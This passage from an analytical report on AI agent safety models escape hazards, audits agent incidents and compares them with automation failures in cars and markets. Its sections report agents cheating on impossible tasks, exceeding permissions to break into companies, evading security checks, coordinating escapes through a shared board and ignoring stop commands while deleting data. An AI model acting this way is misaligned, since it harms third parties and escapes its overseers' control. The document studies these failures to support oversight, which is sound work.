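Here *a* is the chance that the agent attempts something out of scope, and *b* is the chance that the attempt succeeds. If the office agent tries to open the payroll folder in 10% of runs and the lock fails one time in ten, *e* is 1%. Better training mainly lowers *a*, better locks mainly lower *b*, and halving either one halves *e*. The two are not fully independent, since an agent that is blocked may try another route. In one study that Bouke cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them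 out in 41%. An evaluation that reported only the second figure would have missed half of the runs in which the model attempted them.

If the hazards stay constant and *h = s + g + e*, the probability of escape within *K* attempts is

*F(K) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]*

Take ten attempts by an agent that never stops safely (*g* = 0), with completion and escape equally likely:

| Completion and escape hazards, each | Escaped | Completed | Still running after ten attempts |
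|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 81.7% |
| 0.10 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 10.7% |

In the first row, *h* is 0.02. The chance of ten attempts passing without escape or completion is 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%. Escape accounts for half of the remainder, or 9.1%. (Bouke gives 9.2%, apparently a rounding error.) The ratio of escape to completion is the same in both rows, yet the risk of escape within ten attempts is almost five times as high in the second. An operator therefore can't work out the risk from a safety test that reports only this ratio, or only a rate without the number of attempts. The formula can also be used to limit attempts. At the lower hazards, an operator who will accept a 5% chance of escape would need to stop the agent after five attempts, because a sixth raises the total to 5.7%.

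When a task is impossible, *s* is zero. With an escape hazard of 0.01 and no safe stopping, the chance of escape reaches 63% after 100 attempts and approaches certainty as the agent continues. If the agent also has a 9% chance of giving up on each attempt, the total chance of escape never exceeds 10%, however long it runs. Persistence is useful in a programmer's assistant, but if an agent never gives up on an impossible task, its run can end only in escape.

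Agents give up more often when they have a way to do so. ImpossibleBench is a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one group of these tasks, and on 9% when it could flag a task for human review. The option may have reduced the agent's tendency to cheat as well as making it stop more often, and the published totals do not separate the two effects.

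### Many agents at once

The chance that at least one of *N* independent agents escapes has the same form as the chance of a mistaken Patriot attack:

*1 − (1 − F(K))ᴺ*

If each agent has a 9.1% chance of escaping, the chance of at least one escape is 62% with ten agents and 99% with fifty. At 44.6% per agent, it is 99.7% with ten. Even at one in 10,000 per agent, it is 63% if a company runs 10,000 agents, and OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands for its July tests. A rate that looks negligible in a few hundred test runs can therefore make at least one escape almost certain in a large deployment.

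Independence is a strong assumption, because copies of one model working on similar tasks tend to make similar choices. Without independence, the chance of at least one escape among ten agents, each with a 9.1% risk, could lie anywhere between 9.1% and 91%. The lower end is less comforting than it looks, because it applies when the agents always behave alike, so that if one escapes, all ten do.

Agents that communicate can also change each other's hazards. According to METR, most of what the July agents shared on their board concerned ways to cheat, and dozens or even hundreds of agents with different exercises worked together on methods that would help them all. As a baseline for experiments, Bouke suggests that a group that shares its findings might behave like a single agent with as many attempts as the whole group. Sharing could also alter the hazards themselves, for instance if an agent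 that would have given up reads about a method that seems to work.

An agent can cheat on a score without leaving its permitted scope, but the July agents went from cheating to breaking into a company in three days, strongly influenced by what they read on the board. The share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% once one agent had posted a method that worked. METR also describes agents persuading others to sacrifice their own chances of success. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated to end its run early for an experiment that would help the group, but agreed after others urged it to go ahead. The channel between agents is therefore a hazard in itself, and operators cannot detect it by testing one agent at a time.

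### An audit of 22 incidents

Bouke also searched for public incidents from January 2025 to September 2026 in which a language-model agent caused or tried to cause an effect outside its permitted scope. Each incident needed a first-hand report, such as one from the developer or a regulator, rather than press coverage alone. Of the 22 incidents that qualified, 21 happened during testing or training, and the other, the Replit deletion, happened while a customer was using the agent.

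| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did an action take effect outside the permitted scope? | Yes in 20; the other 2 were experiments designed to contain it |
| Could the agent have completed the task within its scope? | No in 6, unknown in 9 |
| Did the agent stop or ask for help? | It continued in 13; the reports on 5 do not mention stopping |
| Was there an open route to the internet from an environment meant to be isolated? | Yes in 19 |
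| Did several agents communicate? | Yes in 7, always through a channel nobody had intended for it |

Like Kumar and colleagues' registry, the audit consists mostly of failures, so the 20 escapes do not show how often boundaries fail. The audit also cannot be used to estimate *a* or *b*, because the reports omit the number of attempts the environment blocked before one succeeded.

Some of the answers are also uncertain. A second reader of the same reports agreed with the first in only 55% of cases on whether the task was possible. Most of these disagreements arose because one reader inferred an answer where the other recorded "unknown". The two agreed in 77% of cases on whether the agent had stopped. Companies could remove much of this doubt by stating in each report whether the task was possible and whether the agent had a working way to stop.

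The research literature has a similar gap. Bouke examined 102 agent safety evaluations, and none recorded everything needed to estimate the hazards. Seventy-nine of them counted an agent that ran out of attempts as having failed, although it might have escaped on its next try.

### Is "rogue" the right word?

Critics of the word "rogue" argue that it blames the model for other people's mistakes. OpenAI set unsolvable exercises on a system where supposedly isolated agents could leave each other messages. Anthropic's models attacked real companies after being told in their instructions that nothing around them was real. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* states that "the cause was not a model deciding to break out". The exercises also required hacking, so it is hardly surprising that the agents hacked. On this view, "rogue" is convenient for the companies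 because it makes an open network connection sound like bad luck rather than negligence.

The other side can accept all of these facts, because a weak boundary explains why an attempt succeeded but not why the agent made it. The agents at OpenAI carried on even though their instructions ruled out other methods and they had written that Hugging Face was outside their task. Other agents in comparable situations stopped. Google's Gemini entered three real systems during security exercises, and each time it stopped once it recognised that the target was real. Anthropic blamed the faulty connection only in part. It also found that Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The Australian agent did not have the excuse of a hacking exercise. Ordinary work also includes many tasks that turn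 out to be impossible, such as finding a document that somebody has shredded.

*The Missing Boundary*, an experiment that Bouke cites, supports both sides, because clear rules and removing the opportunity each reduced violations. Agents acted beyond their permissions in 55% of runs when the rules had become unclear and an opportunity was available. In the other three combinations of rules and opportunity, the rate was between 0% and 9%. In a further set of high-risk settings, restoring the original rules cut the rate from 62% to 0% while the opportunity remained. The July agents had a clear rule and an opportunity, which suggests that agents may follow a rule in a short experiment but stop following it over several days of failure.

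Much of the disagreement disappears when speakers specify whether they mean that the agents exceeded their permission, pursued an aim nobody had set, or resisted correction. The Hugging Face agents exceeded their permission, and their own reasoning shows that many of them recognised this. Whether they pursued an aim nobody had set is less clear. They were still trying to pass their exercises, but some gave up their own chances of passing to help the group, which nobody had asked them to do. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had rewarded cooperation between agents in certain cases, which may explain the habit. The evidence that they resisted correction is weak. They evaded automatic security checks, but METR found very little reasoning about hiding from people, and the agents that lost access on 13 July mostly waited or reported the loss to the board. In Anthropic's four incidents,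 it is doubtful even that the agents knowingly exceeded their permission, because their instructions had misdescribed the situation.

The choice of word can determine who has to fix what. Calling an agent rogue points to its training, while calling the test faulty points to the network and the task. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published after its incidents, describes changing the test environment to include a program that blocks an attempt to break out, ends the task and alerts a person. In Bouke's model, this adds another way for a run to end before an escape. The program would also have helped in the January incident, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task but the command failed because somebody had configured it wrongly. The agent tried to give up seven more times, but the run continued.

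## Human takeover and automatic stopping

Anthropic's new program ends the agent's task and alerts a person. Most autonomous systems depend on stopping, human takeover, or both as a fallback. These fallbacks sound safe mainly because people picture them in easy conditions, with a driver already watching the road or a car stopping on an empty one.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the weakness of human takeover in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), when automation was mostly found in factories, power stations and cockpits. She described designers who consider people unreliable and automate as much human work as possible, leaving workers the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Usually the workers have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

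Taking over is hard for someone who has only been watching. An experienced worker can move a process to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, but this skill fades without use, and an unpractised worker overshoots the target and then over-corrects. People who ran a plant by hand would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone summoned by an alarm does not have that time, and needs more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

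Watching an automatic system is difficult too. Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making workers keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the workers are in a poor position to judge whether those decisions are right.

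Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their workers get the least practice. Workers could control the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator, although a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

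There is still reason to keep people involved. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), engineers tend to treat the variability of human behaviour as a liability, although their procedures and automation would not work without it. But people can only adapt to situations they have noticed.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated system was driving, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel to intervene if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

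| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Automated system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 71 | Has not detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | 71 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 72 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle"; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 70 | Finds an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
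| 1.2 | 70 | Finds a bicycle in its path, too late to steer round it; holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1.0 | 69 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | 65 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 63 | Switches off because the driver has taken over | Turns the wheel |

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not allowed for people crossing away from marked crossings.

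Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give the system time to check the hazard, or the safety driver time to take over, but she was not alerted when it began. The system also would not brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision it could no longer avoid. If it had braked at its permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds before impact, and the brakes had responded instantly, the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 28 km/h instead of 63 km/h.

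The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and this braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre got similar results with a dummy on a closed track.

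The safety driver had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes. Her phone was streaming a video throughout the trip. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. A camera filmed her, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed such recordings. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

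### How far a car travels before someone takes over

A car that travels at speed *v* during a takeover delay *t*, and then brakes with deceleration *a*, needs a total distance of

*d = vt + v² / 2a*

The Uber car was travelling at about 20 metres per second, and on that road it could brake at about 9 metres per second squared.

| Delay before braking | Distance before braking starts | Total distance to stop |
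|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 22 m |
| 1 second | 20 m | 42 m |
| 2 seconds | 40 m | 62 m |
| 3 seconds | 60 m | 82 m |
| 5 seconds | 100 m | 122 m |

When the safety driver looked up, the car was about 18 metres from the point of impact and needed about 20 to stop, so even an instant reaction would only have made the collision less severe. An attentive driver could have seen the woman by the time the road straightened, 74 metres before the point of impact. By this formula, braking within 2.6 seconds of then would have prevented the collision. The NTSB gives a stricter limit of 1.9 seconds, apparently because it subtracts the whole braking time from the time left before impact without allowing for the car covering less ground each second as it brakes.

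The takeover delay is likely to be longer in a Level 3 car, whose driver is allowed to stop watching the road. If a driver who has been reading takes ten seconds to respond, a car travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway covers 333 metres.

The Tempe crash closely fits Bainbridge's account of monitoring. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. The driver's behaviour could instead be seen as misconduct, because she set down her phone in the car before she left the garage, and a limit on human vigilance hardly excuses that. But Uber had made one person's attention the main protection against a collision without checking whether that person was paying attention. The crash provides little evidence about Bainbridge's other claim, that skills fade, because the driver took over too late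 for her skill to matter.

### What users of software agents can know, see, stop and undo

People who supervise software often have less to look at than a driver does. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 incidents from two public databases, selecting cases in which something went wrong between a working agent and the people who used or encountered it. They sorted the failures into 12 kinds. They rated an incident as low autonomy if a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and as high autonomy if the agent acted alone between check-ins. The eight kinds below are the most relevant to takeover, and one incident can count towards several.

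| | What people could not do | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know | Tell whether they were dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 |
| Know | Tell where information came from or whether anyone had checked it | 184 | 40 |
| See | Follow what the agent was doing or planned to do | 19 | 19 |
| See | Notice an error before it affected later steps or other people | 114 | 38 |
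| Stop | Pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 |
| Stop | Act before a visible failure took effect | 6 | 54 |
| Stop | Regain control by intervening | 25 | 17 |
| Undo | Reverse or correct the result | 22 | 20 |

Failures that people could see but had no time to stop make up 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and about 1% of the others, the largest difference between the two groups. The researchers draw no conclusions from such differences because these are counts of reported incidents, but the direction makes sense. A chatbot's wrong answer usually has no effect until somebody acts on it, whereas an agent may have deleted a file before its user reads about it.

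Sometimes there is time to intervene but the stop command does not work. A director of AI alignment at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw delete emails from her inbox in bulk. She repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but they failed, and she had to get to her computer to end the program. By then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. In an older case, a program at an Australian telecommunications company kept sending technicians on unnecessary visits while staff tried to stop it.

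The study also includes a case of fading attention from 2016, when a Tesla driver in Florida died after his car drove under a lorry crossing the road. He had used the car's Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of his last trip, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. More warnings would probably not have helped, because he had learned over months of use that he could ignore them.

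Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that a user's ability to see, stop and undo a failure depends on the agent's set-up as well as the model. Their incidents illustrate this but cannot prove it, because nobody ran the same model on the same task under two set-ups. The ROGUE-AI experiments are better evidence for a similar claim, because differences between situations mattered far more in them than differences between models. The collection of incidents by Wang, Zhu and colleagues is also incomplete. They checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests they missed about 230 in all. None of the 23 required a new category.

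Developers could give users options between full delegation and switching the agent off. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. An agent that could search but not pay would have returned a list of eggs for sale.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational systems

If nobody can take over in time, the machine has to deal with the failure itself. A system is fail-safe if a failure puts it into a harmless state. Air brakes on trains are fail-safe because a leak in the air pipe lowers the pressure, which applies the brakes. A system is fail-operational if it continues to work after a failure, perhaps less well, for long enough to finish safely. An airliner that loses one engine has to fly on with the other because it has no harmless state while it is in the air. Bainbridge makes a similar distinction, recommending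 automatic shutdown for processes that are simple and cheap to shut down, and including aircraft among those that a person or an automatic system must stabilise.

A car can stop almost anywhere, but a stopped car is harmless only if nothing is about to hit it, nobody is underneath it and no ambulance needs to get past. SAE International uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the risk does not have to be minimal, despite the name, and that SAE International's standard itself disclaims any role in defining safety.

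### Cruise in San Francisco

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, hit the woman and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her six metres at up to 12 km/h.

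Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software was designed to pull over or stay put depending on the type of collision. It mistook this one for a side impact and chose to pull over. The car eventually stopped because the software registered a wheel slipping against the woman's body as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 30 metres. Investigators commissioned by Cruise found no hardware or software fault, so this was a functional insufficiency.

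Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. They could see and hear on a slightly delayed recording that the car had hit someone. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision, and suggests that Cruise may have been reluctant to do this because its cars had been heavily criticised for blocking traffic. Koopman also thinks a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging. This is plausible even after Tempe, because a collision would get the attention of a driver who was watching a video.

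Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and changed it so that a car would stay still after a collision like this one. The company estimated that the old software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, that would be roughly one every two years to five a year. Cruise did not volunteer information about the dragging to several of the regulators and journalists it briefed, although more than 100 of its employees knew about it. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October.

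### Waymo during the power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off electricity to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights in the city that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a taxi sometimes sent a request for remote staff to confirm that it could go, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind.

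After a public hearing, the city's transport authority, SFCTA, reported that more than 1,500 Waymo taxis had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve the car by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

Remote takeover works well when a single car needs help, because a remote worker is likely to be free to respond. Suppose 20 workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If ten requests a minute arrive on a normal evening, hardly any car has to wait. If a power cut raises this to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After an hour, 1,200 cars are waiting, and a new request will take half an hour to reach a worker. These figures are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many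 cars it has for each remote worker.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. After the power cut, it began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes a human check from some decisions in which the software had low confidence.

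A larger emergency could also cut the connection. The outage knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. This seems reasonable, because an earthquake would probably also knock out traffic lights and phone networks, and put many more ambulances on the road.

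### Apollo Go in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, about 100 driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, stopped in traffic lanes in Wuhan, a city in central China. Police said the stoppages began at 8:57 p.m. and that cars had stopped on main roads and elevated expressways, according to TechNode (2026).

Police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" but did not specify which system had failed. They reported no injuries, and the cause was still under investigation when Reuters covered their statement on 1 April.

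Press reports give a more detailed explanation. Customer service staff told local media that the problem involved "network abnormalities", according to EVMagz, and experts quoted by Internet Info Agency (2026) thought a broken communication link was the likely main cause. In July, the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) stated as fact, without naming a source, that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their "minimal risk strategy" and made them stop where they were (*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, 2026). A lost connection fits what people saw, since 100 cars are unlikely to break down at the same moment, but a faulty command or software update could have had the same effect.

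Police said that everyone got out safely, and an officer explained that the doors could be opened but some people hesitated to get out, which is understandable on an elevated expressway. However, 凤凰网 reports that some passengers were stuck for almost two hours, that neither the emergency button nor the telephone in the car brought effective help, and that other drivers hit several of the stationary taxis. A driver travelling at 80 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs almost 70 metres to stop. A driver at that speed who recognised a stationary taxi from any closer would have had to swerve or hit it.

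If the press explanation is right, the cars did what their designers intended by coming to a stable stop without human help. A driverless car that has lost its connection can usually still detect the road and steer, so the cars could have stayed fail-operational for a few minutes and driven to the next exit, or at least to the edge of the road, before making a fail-safe stop.

A proposed compulsory Chinese standard, ready for approval on 16 June 2026, would require an automated driving system that has an unstable connection or loses remote assistance to carry out a reasonable strategy with its own local equipment, according to 凤凰网. The system could not leave the problem to remote staff. Much depends on how "reasonable" is interpreted, because a car can also stop in the fast lane using only local equipment. The rule will achieve little unless regulators test where the cars end up. China also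 suspended new permits for Level 4 cars (Bloomberg, *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage*, 2026) and lifted the suspension in July (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, 2026).

The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, but the cars in Wuhan should have moved. No single rule can prevent both kinds of accident, and making cars quicker to clear the road increases the danger to anyone lying under one. The car has to detect whether it has just hit something, and where every nearby person is, before deciding whether to move. If it cannot, waiting for remote staff is sensible after a single collision, but the staff may not answer during a citywide power cut.

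### Halting a software agent

A user can try to halt an agent in several ways. The weakest is to type "stop", because the model receives the message as text, just as it receives its instructions, and may read it late or carry on anyway. Ending the program from outside does not require the model's cooperation, and doing so finally saved the rest of the Meta director's inbox. An operator can also cancel the agent's passwords or cut its network connection, which works even if nobody knows which computer the agent is running on.

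Companies that run thousands of agents need a way to halt them all at once. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI states that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is much shorter than the days for which OpenAI's agents exchanged messages in July, but longer than the nine seconds in which an agent deleted PocketOS's database and backups.

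If 1,000 agents each use a tool every five seconds, they make 7,000 tool calls in the 35 seconds after somebody orders them to stop. If 0.8% of those calls are irreversible, the share that Anthropic found in its customers' ordinary work, the agents take 56 irreversible actions in that time. Agents that are breaking into a computer system might take many more.

The 35 seconds also start only when somebody gives the order to halt. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to record that one of its agents had broken into the Australian Medicare portal, so a faster halt would have made no difference in that case. An alarm that gives the order automatically would save time, but it would sometimes stop harmless work. A company that loses a day's training to a false alarm may be tempted to make the alarm less sensitive.

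Stopping the model's output does not necessarily stop a script that the agent has started on another company's server or a task that it has scheduled for midnight. A halt can also leave work half done. If an agent moving customer records between databases deletes the old copies before writing the new ones, stopping it between those steps loses the records. Database engineers avoid this with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect either completely or not at all. An agent whose work fits into transactions can stop at any time, but one controlling a water pump may have to hand over control to something else first.

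Neither stopping an agent nor restoring a backup helps once data has leaked or an email has gone out. Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out that designers cannot add an undo function afterwards, because undoing an action depends on what it left intact. While clearing one project's temporary files, a Google agent deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the files largely failed.

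Delays can make some actions reversible. If an email system holds an agent's messages for ten minutes and a bank holds its payments overnight, 35 seconds is plenty of time to stop them. A gym's booking system had no such delay when an agent, testing what it could do there, removed another member from a waiting list. When the agent's user asked it to undo this, it replied that it could not restore the member's place.

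## Failures that spread through critical infrastructure

A failure in the power supply or the financial system can harm millions of people, whereas an agent that removes someone from a gym's waiting list harms one. In a common-cause failure, many units fail at once because they share software, data or a connection, as probably happened with the driverless taxis that stopped in Wuhan. In a cascade, one failure causes the next.

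How far a cascade spreads depends largely on spare capacity. In a simplified example, four power lines share a load of 320 megawatts (MW), so each carries 80 MW, and each has a limit of 100 MW. If one line fails, the other three carry 107 MW each, so they overload and disconnect. With a total load of 280 MW, the three remaining lines would carry 93 MW each and the failure would spread no further.

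Tight coupling, or a lack of slack, can involve time as well as capacity. If a supplier's warehouse robots stop, staff at a hospital that relies on daily deliveries of a drug have until the next morning to find another source. A hospital that keeps a month's supply is loosely coupled to the supplier, because its staff have weeks to find one.

### A thousand copies of one program

Suppose a thousand waterworks run their pumps with the same program, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a software failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, ten or more waterworks stop on the same day only about once in 25,000 years. If every failure comes from a shared fault, such as a date the program cannot process, all thousand stop together about once every three years. Both cases average one stoppage per day, but a neighbouring waterworks can help out only if the failures are independent.

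Most systems fall between these extremes. Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model, in which a share *β* of each unit's failures comes from causes that affect every unit. If each of *n* units fails with probability *p*, the chance that they all fail together is roughly

*P = βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ*

Suppose a pump has two control computers, one as a backup for the other, and each has a 0.001 chance of failing on a given day. If their failures are independent, both fail on one day in a million. If just 5% of failures have a shared cause, both fail on about 51 days in a million. With a third identical computer, all three would fail on one day in a billion if failures were independent, but still on about 50 days in a million if 5% had a shared cause.

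A backup program written by a different team helps more, but the two programs may still fail on the same inputs. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students independently wrote 27 programs from the same specification. In a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. A backup agent built on a different language model may well fail where the first did, since harm in Wang and colleagues' ROGUE-AI experiments depended much more on the situation than on the model.

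On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments because these otherwise unrelated organisations used the same software. CrowdStrike had sent the update to all its customers at once, and later began releasing such updates in stages.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

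The sociologist Perrow set out normal accidents theory in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. The theory classifies systems by their coupling and by whether their parts interact in a predictable sequence ("linear") or in ways that are hard to foresee ("complex").

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear interactions | Post office | Dam |
| Complex interactions | University | Nuclear power station |

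Perrow expected accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems because complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of organisation. Failures in a complex system can create situations that nobody planned for, so operators need freedom to investigate and improvise. Tight coupling leaves them no time for this, so they need to carry out central instructions immediately. Perrow argued that no organisation can provide both this freedom and this central control. He therefore wanted society to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but thought it could live with chemical plants and air travel while making them safer.

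High-reliability researchers replied that some organisations do provide both. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts reported in 1987 that American aircraft carriers run on strict rank most of the time, but even the most junior sailor on the flight deck must suspend flying if they notice a danger. A good safety record can still be partly luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the US nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental detonation, and found a long series of near misses.

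Leveson, by then an engineer at MIT, disagreed with both sides in a 2009 paper with Dulac, Marais and Carroll. They pointed out that air traffic control, a common example of high reliability, is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling by keeping aircraft far apart. On this view, tight coupling is often a design choice that can be reversed. Leveson also distinguishes reliability from safety. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software registered the jolt of the unfolding legs as a landing and shut off the engines. The sensors and software each did what their specifications required, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the crash. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control, in which designers decide which states the system must never enter, such as having its engines off above the ground, and make sure something enforces each limit.

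Perrow's defenders can answer that designers can only enforce limits they have thought of. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) similarly argue that an AI model used in infrastructure and trained on past data copes with ordinary variation but may behave unpredictably in an unprecedented crisis. They do not expect more advanced AI to remove such surprises. Their argument is conceptual, and they acknowledge that people also perform badly in crises.

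Part of the dispute is about the word "unavoidable". A system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe each year will almost certainly have one if it runs long enough, but the chance of one within a century is below 10%. Perrow's theory does not give a yearly probability, so an operator cannot use it to tell whether to expect an accident in ten years or in ten thousand.

### The Flash Crash of May 2010

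On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down about 4%, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the events in a joint report that September.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. It used a program set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This is a reasonable way to sell a large holding, because high volume usually means many buyers, and a seller who supplies only a small part of that volume should not move the price much.

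That afternoon, however, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. They were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The selling program still sold faster as this volume rose. If trading rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, a program set to sell 9% of volume increases its sales from 900 a minute to 4,500, even if there are no new buyers.

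At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover. Meanwhile, programs at many firms that normally quote prices for individual shares stopped trading after unusual price movements. Each firm was sensibly protecting itself from bad data or heavy losses, but together they left some shares with hardly any buyers. Some trades went through at one cent and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% above or below earlier prices.

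The selling program was not enough to cause the crash by itself. The exchange's owner, CME Group, objected that the order made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, later pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he intended to cancel, including on that day, though how much this contributed is disputed. But the selling rule seems to have mattered. The same company had earlier sold a similar quantity over more than five hours, taking price and time into account, whereas the May 2010 program finished in about 20 minutes.

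Within weeks, regulators introduced a five-minute pause in trading of any large company's shares if the price moved by 10% in five minutes. In 2013 they replaced this with a moving price band outside which a share cannot trade. They also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market. The old rule required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell by only about 9% that day. Trading now stops for 15 minutes after a fall of 7% in the S&P 500, again after 13%, and for the rest of the day after 20%.

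### Knight Capital in August 2012

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because one of its programs failed. The program divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC described the failure in a 2013 order against the company.

The program included a function called Power Peg, which kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without checking whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012 Knight wrote code for a new type of order and reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. When the market opened, the signal started Power Peg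 on the eighth server, where it could no longer detect that an order was complete.

Power Peg was designed to send small orders until a large one was complete, but it needed a working counter to stop. Without one, it turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those as well. Returning to an earlier version is normally a sensible response, but here it turned a fault on one server into a common-cause failure on all eight.

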